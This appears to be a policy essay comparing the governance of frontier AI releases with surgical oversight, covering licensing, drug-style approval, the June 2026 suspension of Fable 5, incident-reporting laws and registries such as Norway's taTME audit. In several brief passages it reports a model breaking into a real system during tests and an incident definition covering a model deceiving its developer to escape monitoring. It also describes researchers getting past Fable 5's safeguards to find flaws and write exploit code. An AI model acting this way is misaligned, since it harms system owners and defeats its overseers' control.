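Since August, Anthropic has let business customers have Mythos 5 scan code they own, without giving them access to the model itself. Customers receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. According to SecurityWeek, a person has to approve each fix. The arrangement resembles sending a patient to a specialist centre, since the patient benefits from an operation that the local surgeon does not learn to do. It could reach far more defenders than a list of trusted users, because customers who cannot give the model instructions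 have much less opportunity to misuse it.

### When vetting is worth keeping

Vetting works best for models that a developer runs on its own servers, because the developer can monitor approved users and close a single account without withdrawing the model from everyone. Vetting also requires software that can recognise requests involving the dangerous ability. Hacking meets this condition fairly well, although much legitimate work looks the same. Vetting is unsuited to flattery by the model, because the people harmed are ordinary users with no bad intent.

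The restricted ability should also be narrow. Filters that divert most biology questions hinder thousands of students and researchers to stop a very small number of people, and each additional subject a developer restricts means more honest users have to apply for access. For harm caused by a model acting on its own, developers would do better to use surgery's test of whether the user can contain that harm.

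A restriction also needs a review date. The GPT-5.6 preview ended after 13 days, but Glasswing and Trusted Access began without an end date. If a restriction continues after the danger has passed, it mostly just gives approved users a commercial privilege. At each review, the developer could publish how many reported flaws maintainers had fixed, how often the restriction had blocked legitimate work, and how many approved users it had caught misusing the model. The developer would have a reason to extend the restriction if maintainers were still fixing serious flaws quickly. If an open-weight model could already do the same things, the developer should lift the restriction and spend the money on repairs.

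## Who can refuse permission

A developer that restricts a model decides for itself whom to trust and when to open the model to everyone. Surgeons have less freedom, because a licensing body, a hospital or an insurer can refuse them. However, these organisations mostly judge people and places, and rarely the operation itself.

### Who can stop a surgeon

A surgeon needs a medical licence from a state medical board in the United States or from the General Medical Council in Britain. Doctors who prove dangerous or dishonest can lose it. But the licence is very broad. An American one usually covers all of medicine and surgery, so it doesn't bar a psychiatrist from removing a gallbladder.

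A hospital would stop a psychiatrist who tried to operate, because surgeons need its permission, known as privileges, for each type of procedure they perform there. The hospital looks at their training, past cases and references. If a surgeon wants to add a new operation, it may first require a course and several supervised cases. This is the closest most surgeons come to a stage gate, but the hospital mainly checks whether the surgeon can do the operation safely in its theatres. It may have no better evidence than the surgeon on whether the operation works, and it may want the patients a new technique attracts.

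Health insurers come closer to judging the operation, since they can refuse to pay for one they consider experimental. Their refusal does not forbid the operation, but few patients can afford major surgery themselves. However, insurers may not notice a new variant if the surgeon bills for it as the old operation. Colleagues can stop sending patients to a surgeon or report poor results to the hospital.

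Britain also has the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses new procedures and can recommend that surgeons use one only in research, or not at all. Its recommendations are guidance, so a surgeon who ignores them has to answer to the hospital, not to a regulator like the one for drugs.

All these checks can fail for years. The English surgeon Ian Paterson performed mastectomies that left breast tissue behind, which was not a recognised treatment for cancer. Colleagues raised concerns in 2003, but his main hospital did not suspend him until 2011. He was struck off in 2017, after a court convicted him of wounding patients.

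### Nobody strikes off an AI developer

The people who build and release frontier models don't need a licence, and no professional body can bar them from the work. A company can dismiss an engineer who hides a bad test result, but a competitor can then hire that engineer.

| Who can stop a surgeon | What they judge | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing body | The doctor's training and conduct | None |
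| Hospital | Whether this surgeon may do this procedure here | Cloud companies, which can decline to offer a model |
| Health insurer | Whether to pay for the operation | Large customers, which can decline to buy |
| Colleagues | The surgeon's skill and results | Outside testers and other companies, which can report faults |

The equivalents are weak because a developer can sell directly to the public. A surgeon without a hospital has nowhere to operate.

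The United States has tried licensing software engineers. In 2013, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the examinations that states use to license engineers, introduced one for software. It attracted 81 candidates in total, and the council dropped it after April 2019. Most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, so few programmers had any reason to take it. The low turnout therefore doesn't show that software engineers would refuse to take an examination they needed.

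In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposed requiring engineers who build commercial AI products to hold a licence. The profession would set technical standards and discipline its own members, as doctors do. Sharma argues that engineers who owe a duty to the public could resist employers who put profit first.

One objection to licensing is that examiners need an agreed body of knowledge to test. The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers around 2000 because it thought this was premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. Methods for making AI models safe are less settled than ordinary programming was then, and an examination written in 2024 would already be out of date. A licence would also keep out some capable people, including many who learned the work without a degree.

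Hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, but executives decide when to release it, so striking off one engineer would not stop the release. In construction, many projects cannot go ahead until a licensed engineer has stamped the drawings. A law could similarly require a licensed person to sign a model's safety report. That person could refuse, and would risk their career by signing a false report. But the company could look for someone more willing to sign, so the arrangement would work only if the profession punished members who signed carelessly.

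### Required tests joined to a veto

Drug regulators judge the product as well as the people. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as putting it on sale. Governments can also require tests without having the power to refuse a release, or restrict who enters a market without requiring experiments.

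Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers reinforce each other. A regulator that can refuse a product can also insist on how the firm tests it, because the firm needs the regulator to accept the results. Firms run more tests if they expect the regulator to set a higher standard than their own. They also have a reason to behave well after an approval. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so a company with a successful drug still needs the regulator's trust to get the next one approved. This incentive could be stronger in AI, where companies replace their main models every few months.

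But approval regulation works for drugs under particular conditions. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met those conditions, though some of them have changed since.

| Condition | How medicine meets it | Frontier AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law defines what counts as a new drug | Little change: developers still alter models under the same name |
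| Known firms | A sponsor applies for each drug and answers for it | Better for the leading developers, worse for those who modify open-weight models |
| Measurable risk | Researchers know most of the likely harms and have large samples | Better for hacking, still poor for rare or new harms |
| Visible testing | The regulator knows of each trial and sees its results | More outside testing, much of it voluntary |
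| Visible development | Insurers, pharmacies and the police make unapproved drugs hard to sell widely | Large training runs are detectable, later modification much less so |
| Supporting professions and institutions | Doctors, pharmacists and courts control how people use drugs | Safety auditing is beginning, but there is no licensed profession |

The number of firms now looks manageable. In 2024 it was unclear whether AI development would stay concentrated or spread to many small organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, counted roughly five frontier laboratories. It suggested that, with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But this count leaves out the companies that download an open-weight model and retrain it.

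Measurement has improved most for cyberattacks, where OpenAI's tests could distinguish Astra from its less dangerous predecessor. But a drug regulator would be unlikely to accept a dose measured as imprecisely as METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Carpenter and Ezell thought the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk was perhaps the greatest obstacle. Researchers have no sample of AI catastrophes comparable to the thousands of patients in drug studies.

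Testing became more common while the legal duty to report the results got weaker. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote, an order by President Biden required developers of some powerful models to report test results to the government. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have since tested leading models before release, but mostly because the developers agreed to it. Banks are supervised much more closely. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter.

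They do not claim that drug regulation works perfectly or that it would be best for AI. Companies promised 85 studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26. A regulator has the most power before approval, which is a serious weakness when a product can turn out to be more capable after release.

Drug law also took decades to reach its present form. In 1906, American officials could inspect and remove most drugs only after they were on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and since 1962 manufacturers have had to prove that their drugs work. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could learn enough from lighter AI rules to design better ones. They also see a danger in waiting, because the worst AI harms might leave no chance to learn from the first mistake.

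### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government stopped a frontier model without any of this machinery. It had just set up a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a process for models with advanced hacking abilities. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer would be able to:

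- ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

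A voluntary scheme leaves gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers might decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, before the scheme existed. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

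Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but said the government had offered only verbal evidence. In its view, the method was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if this were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release new ones, because every safeguard in use can be beaten in some way.

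The government seems to have seen the matter very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the public account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials the method. The officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the method made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a last resort.

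The dispute ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

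Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new filter. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration. It also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

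If that is right, the old safeguards were good enough and the suspension achieved little. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose. The government did not publish its own evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials overreacted or knew something they could not reveal. Anthropic also took less than three weeks to build a filter that blocked the method, which somewhat supports the officials who had asked for a repair.

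The legal tool was poorly suited to the problem. The Commerce Department was probably relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials had used such letters fairly often for semiconductors, but never on this scale. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it. The ban also depended on nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to sort its users, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped to repair it could not.

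### "No one knows"

Critics from several parts of the political spectrum objected less to the government stopping a model than to how it did so. The day after the suspension, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged it against three principles: people should know the rules, know them in advance, and face only officials who act within their authority. The commentary objected that the public heard of the order from Anthropic, that nobody in the industry had expected it, and that its legal basis was doubtful. It added that like cases should be treated alike, yet other companies with capable hacking models had received no such letter.

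A month later, Cato's Londoño wrote in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release", or what would make such models safe enough. Londoño opposes drug-style approval for AI but thinks the government's approach may be worse. He argues that a formal regulator would at least have to give technical reasons and hear appeals, and that Congress would supervise it. He says the present arrangement amounts to "a licensing system in disguise", because companies that decline the supposedly voluntary tests can expect retaliation.

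The R Street Institute, another think tank that favours free markets, called the directive the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed. The disclaimer covers only the order's own section, so it did not prevent officials from using another law, but a developer that had read the order would have been just as surprised by the directive.

Favouritism was a particular worry because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, and Sacks gives a different motive. A published standard would have made it easier to tell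 which explanation was right.

Hospitals also have to act before they know all the facts. They can suspend a surgeon at once if patients may be in danger. But American law protects the hospital's reviewers from most claims for damages only if the process is fair, which normally means telling the surgeon the reasons and holding a hearing, even if the hearing comes after the suspension. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private. The government's power to act quickly was defensible, since it could not have waited for a hearing if faced with a real cyber weapon, but it could easily have held an equivalent hearing afterwards.

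Two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI began the GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that officials were improvising a licensing regime. OpenAI called its participation voluntary, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

### The law by December 2026

No federal statute yet requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would require permission or come close to requiring it. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

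| Proposal | Who would test | How a model could be stopped | Other main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before release | A full licensing regime for advanced models |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
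| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Binding standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions |

MONITOR is the clearest case of approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. If the regulator does nothing, a developer that needs approval has to wait, whereas one facing only a power to block can go ahead. A staff shortage would therefore delay safe models under MONITOR, but could let dangerous ones through under a law that relied on blocking. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argued that, under the framework it examined, a gate is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models.

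Under SAFE AI, models would be tested before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. This would cover internal use, which a release gate misses. The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises due process and limits the commerce secretary's emergency power to a "serious and immediate danger". But Hashim and colleagues point out that this power would start almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. For much of that time, the secretary could stop a model before the standards for judging it were in force. A short interim standard, published with the law, would avoid repeating June's problem.

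The bills also show how far opinion in Congress had shifted on overriding state AI laws. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

States have so far concentrated on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In July, Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor can find that a company has broken its own safety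 rules, but an annual audit cannot gate each release, since a company that brings out a new model every two months would release six between audits.

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Auditors could become one of the supporting professions that Carpenter and Ezell found missing. Whether they do depends largely on who pays and appoints them, because a developer can replace an auditor who is too strict. Under an earlier House draft, CAISI would have licensed the verification organisations, which would have given auditors something to lose if they were too lenient. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that such audits could expose trade secrets.

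Some developers have asked for a gate themselves. Shortly before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

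### For and against a statutory gate

The best argument for a statute is that the United States already has a gate of sorts. Officials stopped one model in June and delayed another, so a statute would add published rules to a power the government already uses. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, said after the Fable order that the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations, but under clear rules that guard against impulse and favouritism. Anthropic took much the same position in its complaint about the order.

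A statutory gate would also ease the conflict of interest in voluntary schemes, where developers judge their own models. A company that delays a model loses sales to competitors that don't, and a gate that applied to all of them would remove some of the pressure to release.

Delay is the most obvious drawback. The American drug regulator aims to decide on a standard application in about ten months. Suppose five developers each release six new models a year, about as often as ChatGPT's default model got a new name in 2026. If each review took ten months, the reviewing agency would have about 25 models under review at any time, and most would be obsolete before it finished. With a 30-day limit, it would be reviewing two or three at a time. Routine updates should not need permission, since even a short delay can keep people on a less safe version.

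Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large developers can afford lawyers and compliance departments that a new competitor cannot, so they may welcome rules that would ruin a smaller firm. Large developers also help write the rules. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent. So Sacks's charge is not absurd, although Amodei's November plan would put heavy burdens on Anthropic too. Limiting the gate to models above a hazard threshold would spare most small firms, because few of them can build such models.

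Politics could still influence decisions under a statute. SAFE AI would let the commerce secretary block a model, and a commerce secretary sent the letter in June. Londoño points out that drug approval can be political as well. But a statute could require written reasons that name the test the model failed, and let a court review the decision quickly. That would make it harder to stop one company's model while leaving a competitor's equally dangerous model on sale.

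Foreign developers would still not need permission unless they wanted to sell in the United States, and nobody could recall an open-weight model published abroad. The history of drug regulation gives a little reason to doubt some critics' prediction that AI companies will move to the country with the weakest rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once regulated drugs more loosely than the United States and later tightened its rules. But a drug company has to satisfy the regulator wherever it sells, while people anywhere can download a model.

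A gate modeled on hospital permission would be less burdensome than drug approval. A hospital gives a surgeon permission for a type of procedure rather than for each operation. It supervises the surgeon's early cases of a new procedure and can withdraw permission if the results are poor. A regulator could similarly license a developer to release models below a published hazard threshold without asking each time. A model that crossed the threshold would need its own approval, and the agency would have 30 days to decide. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model only to vetted users. This would let defenders use the model despite the delay while keeping an untested model from the public.

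## Registries and incident reports

A regulator can withdraw permission over poor results only if someone has recorded the results. Surgeons record theirs in registries. AI companies keep detailed logs of how people use their models, and governments have begun to require reports of serious incidents, but hardly anyone combines the logs with the reports.

### Why registries count every case

The National Joint Registry covers hip, knee and other joint replacements in England, Wales, Northern Ireland, the Isle of Man and Guernsey. The registry collects details of each patient and reports how long each type of implant lasts and how results differ between hospitals and surgeons, according to its *Introduction to Annual Report 2024*. It has recorded more than 4.5 million operations since April 2003, according to HQIP's *National Joint Registry Annual Report 2025* (2025).

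A surgeon who sees five patients with failed hip implants can't work out the failure rate without knowing how many people had that implant. If 50 did, the rate is 10 per cent, and if 5,000 did, it is 0.1 per cent. The count also has to be nearly complete, because surgeons may be slower to report their bad results. Suppose they report 60 per cent of their operations, of which 4 per cent fail, while 10 per cent of the unreported ones fail. The registry will show a failure rate of 4 per cent when the true rate is 6.4 per cent. To guard against this, Britain's National Joint Registry compares its entries with hospitals' own records. Its *Data Completeness and quality* puts completeness at 97.66 per cent for the year to March 2023.

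IDEAL originally left registries until stage 4, but in 2019 Hirst and colleagues recommended starting them as early as stage 1, so that innovators could pool what they learned. On scientific grounds, they prefer registries of everyone with a particular disease to registries of everyone who has a particular operation, but they warn that disease registries are hard to set up and rarely last. They recommend collecting as little data as possible and deciding in advance which warning signs will trigger an analysis. They also want independent supervision, because device makers often help pay for registries and do not like competitors to see their results.

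### How Norway stopped an operation

Surgeons treat most rectal cancer by removing the rectum together with the fatty tissue around it, an operation called total mesorectal excision. Reaching the lowest part of the rectum from the abdomen is difficult in a narrow pelvis, especially in obese men. Around 2010 surgeons began to operate on that part through the anus instead. They hoped this transanal version, taTME, would remove tumours more cleanly and spare more patients a permanent colostomy bag.

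A Norwegian hospital first used taTME in October 2014, and six others later tried it. In February 2017 the Norwegian Directorate of Health advised surgeons to use it only in clinical trials. Only one of the seven hospitals wrote a trial protocol, and none applied to a research ethics committee, according to *Lack of a national overview of patients who underwent taTME* (2022), part of an inquiry by Ukom, the state commission that investigates failures in Norwegian health care.

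In March 2018 surgeons at the Radium Hospital in Oslo noticed three patients whose cancer had come back in several parts of the pelvis. All three had undergone taTME elsewhere in the region. Ukom's *Timeline for use of taTME* (2022) traces what followed. By September the hospital knew of five recurrences. In October, after seeing preliminary results for just over 100 patients, Norwegian surgeons agreed to stop using taTME and to audit every case. This was four years after the operation's first use in Norway and about seven months after the first warning.

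The national colorectal cancer registry had not revealed the problem because its form had no box for taTME, although some surgeons had asked for a way to record it. Ukom concluded that the discovery was "almost a coincidence", since it depended on the region sending every patient with recurrent rectal cancer to one hospital. If those patients had gone to several hospitals, staff at each might have seen one unusual case and not looked into it further.

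The auditors had to collect the data from each hospital, and they published their results in December 2019, more than a year after the halt. Wasmuth, Færden and colleagues (2020) report in *Transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer has been suspended in Norway* that the cancer had come back locally in 12 of 157 patients (7.6 per cent). Some patients had had the operation too recently for a recurrence to show. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated a rate of 11.6 per cent at 2.4 years (95 per cent confidence interval 6.6 to 19.9), compared with 2.4 per cent (1.4 to 4.3) among patients in the national registry. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk was 6.7 times as high (2.9 to 15.3). The problem had not shown up in the registry, but the registry's data provided the comparison that confirmed it.

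An international taTME registry began in July 2014, and three Norwegian hospitals sent it data. In *Evolution of transanal total mesorectal excision according to the IDEAL framework*, Roodbeen, lo Conte and colleagues (2019) report that surgeons left cancer at or very near the cut edge in only 2.7 per cent of the registry's first 720 cases. Pathologists could measure this encouraging result within days, but recurrence took longer to appear. In *Norwegian moratorium on transanal total mesorectal excision*, Larsen, Pfeffer and Kørner give early figures in which the median time to recurrence was 11 months, and they point out that some possible causes of recurrence leave no trace in the tissue removed.

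The international registry did reveal other harms, including injuries to the urethra, which are rare in the conventional operation. Together with an American registry, it also showed that carbon dioxide, which surgeons use to inflate the pelvis, got into the bloodstream in 25 of 6,375 operations. A surgeon who had done 40 operations would have had only about a 15 per cent chance of seeing this. In a later analysis of 2,653 patients, surgeons were more likely to leave cancer behind when tumours were very low or lay towards the front. *The ACPGBI recommends pause for reflection on transanal total mesorectal excision* points out that surgeons often give these features as reasons to choose taTME.

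### The operation or the learning curve?

Surgeons still disagree about how much of the Norwegian result came from the operation itself and how much from inexperience. The best evidence for inexperience comes from the Netherlands, where Van Oostendorp, Belgers and colleagues audited all 624 taTME operations for rectal cancer at six hospitals and grouped them by how many the hospital had already done (*The learning curve of transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer*, 2021). In a later randomised trial at 16 Chinese centres, Zeng, Luo and colleagues compared taTME with ordinary keyhole surgery, using expert teams that had each already done at least 50 taTME operations (*Transanal vs Laparoscopic Total Mesorectal Excision and 3-Year Disease-Free Survival*, 2025).

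| Group | Patients | Estimated local recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, all taTME | 157 | 11.6% at 2.4 years |
| Netherlands, each hospital's first 10 | 60 | 14.0% at 3 years |
| Netherlands, cases 11 to 40 | 180 | 5.3% at 3 years |
| Netherlands, case 41 onwards | 384 | 5.9% at 3 years |
| China, taTME by experienced teams | 544 | 3.6% at 3 years |
| China, keyhole surgery from the abdomen | 545 | 4.4% at 3 years |

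Three of the seven Norwegian hospitals stopped after a few operations, so nearly all the patients had surgery at the other four. If those four had each matched the Dutch rates, Norway's overall rate would have been about 8 per cent, compared with the observed 11.6 per cent. The lower figure is still within the confidence interval, so the learning curve could explain most of the Norwegian result.

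But training had not removed the learning curve. Surgeons at Norway's four main hospitals had attended workshops in England or Spain. In an earlier Dutch study, *Locoregional recurrences after transanal total mesorectal excision of rectal cancer during implementation*, 12 of 120 patients had a recurrence even though the 12 hospitals had followed a structured programme with supervision. Peacock and Chang (2020) add in *Is the learning curve the Achilles heel of surgical innovation?* that the Norwegian taTME patients had less advanced cancers than the national group, so their results should have been better.

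The Chinese trial shows that taTME can be safe when experienced teams do it, but not that a hospital should start doing it. The trial also excluded patients whose scans showed cancer at the likely cut edge, and its patients were slimmer than the Dutch ones. Norway's decision to stop was reasonable even if inexperience explains all of its poor results. With seven hospitals sharing 157 operations over four years, many patients would have continued to be treated by teams still learning the procedure, and the standard operation already had good results.

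No one could have worked this out from taTME cases alone. Surgeons elsewhere called the operation "safe and effective" after treating 100 patients. Gachabayov, Bergamaschi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Oncological monitoring after transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal neoplasia* that the claim meant little without a comparison group.

### Metal-on-metal hips

The National Joint Registry recorded which implant each patient received, so researchers could compare devices without going from hospital to hospital. Smith, Dieppe and colleagues (2012), in *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements*, used it to study 402,051 hip replacements, including 31,171 in which a metal ball moved against a metal socket. Among younger women, surgeons had to redo 6.1 per cent of metal-on-metal hips with a 46-millimetre ball within five years, compared with 1.6 per cent of hips with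 a 28-millimetre ball and a plastic socket. Larger metal balls failed sooner, although manufacturers had introduced them to make hips last longer.

The BMJ reported that figures from the registry led to the worldwide recall in 2010 of DePuy's ASR, a metal-on-metal hip implant. Australian reports and surgeons' own data had already pointed to a problem for several years. According to a later registry report, surgeons had replaced 29 per cent of ASR hips within six years of implanting them. Even a nearly complete registry can't reveal a slow failure before it happens. Gathering the evidence took four to five years, according to a University of Bristol news release, and by then more than 500,000 Americans and 40,000 people in Britain had metal-on-metal hips.

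### What AI has instead

No AI registry records both uses and outcomes. There are several partial substitutes.

| Source | Who reports | What triggers a report | What the public sees | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with editors checking | An alleged harm or near miss | Every accepted incident, with links to articles | 233 incidents for 2024 alone |
| OECD's AI incidents monitor | Software that scans the news | Articles about harm or possible harm | Grouped articles and trends | Thousands |
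| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may also report | A "critical safety incident" | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | No official count yet |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same kinds of incident | Annual reports by a state office | None: in force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | Nothing routinely | No official count |
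| Usage analysis | Developers, by choice | Their own publication schedule | Shares of use by topic | Occasional studies and data series |
| Anthropic's stored Fable 5 traffic | Nobody: Anthropic keeps it for 30 days | Every use | Nothing routinely | Not applicable |

The two American laws set short deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California requires a warning to the authorities within 24 hours.

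But California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers injury or death caused by theft of a model's weights or by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery or the death of a man whom a chatbot had advised to stay at home with chest pain. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified either, because nobody was hurt.

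The European duty to report serious incidents covers more, including a single death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious damage to property or the environment, if the model directly or indirectly led to any of these. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, allows ten days for a first report of a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act has a similar duty for high-risk systems. But a developer can report a death only if it learns of it, and the family may not know that a chatbot was involved.

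California requires the developer to give the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. It does not require the number of people who were using the model in the same way. Without that number, a reader could not tell from three reports about one developer and one about another which had the safer model. This hardly matters for disasters, since one is enough to justify an investigation, but it matters a great deal for common harms, which these laws mostly leave out.

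### Counting newspaper articles

Public databases cover more ordinary harms, but they depend heavily on what journalists choose to report. The AI Incident Database gained 56 per cent more incidents for 2024 than for 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million to 300 million. These figures cannot be combined into a rate of harm per user, because many of the incidents involved other systems, such as face recognition and software for making fake videos, and nobody knows how many people used those. The rise in incidents could reflect more harm, more use or more interest from the press.

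Duplicate reports are easier to deal with than missing ones. A lawsuit against a well-known company may produce fifty articles, while a faulty benefits system in a small town may produce none. The AI Incident Database groups articles about the same event into one incident, which corrects for duplicates but not for events that received no coverage.

A case reported in the press can still be valuable, just as three patients were enough to alert the Radium Hospital. Journalists and lawyers sometimes obtain the whole conversation, which may expose a fault that the developer's tests missed. Databases like these are useful for identifying what can go wrong, as long as nobody treats their totals as rates.

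### Plenty of uses, few outcomes

AI developers that run models on their own servers have the denominator that incident databases lack, because they can count almost every conversation and identify which version of the model answered. Their usage records are more complete than most surgical registries.

| Field | Joint registry | Developer's logs | Public incident database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected | A known patient | An account, often with no reliable age or medical history | Sometimes a name |
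| Product | The exact implant | The snapshot and settings, if the developer keeps them | Often only a brand name |
| Operator | Surgeon and hospital | Usually the user | Often unclear |
| Share of uses counted | About 98% | Nearly all, but none for downloaded open-weight models | Unknown |
| Outcome | Later surgery, years afterwards | Rarely known | The alleged harm |
| Comparison | Other implants | Other versions | None |
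| Access | Published analyses | The developer decides | Anyone |

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI could count the conversations and grade the model's answers, but it could not tell how many of those people were alive and doing better a month later.

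Keeping logs for longer would help only with some harms. Thirty days of logs is enough to catch many hackers. But the first Norwegian recurrences typically appeared 11 months after surgery, and if a harm from AI took that long to appear, a developer that deleted conversations after thirty days would have no record to check. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that a model had broken into a real system in January. It could discover this only because it still had the transcripts of its tests.

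### Did the model cause the harm?

Even a complete record of outcomes would not show what caused them. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had the same rate, about 108,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the model had no effect. Some would have talked to it shortly before they died, but their deaths would not show whether the model raises or lowers the rate overall. A 1 per cent change in either direction would be more than 1,000 deaths a year, and nobody could detect it from press reports.

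Researchers can sometimes answer the question by comparing groups, as the Norwegian auditors did. A developer could release an update to a random half of its users and compare outcomes between the two halves, but someone would first have to collect those outcomes, usually by linking accounts to health records.

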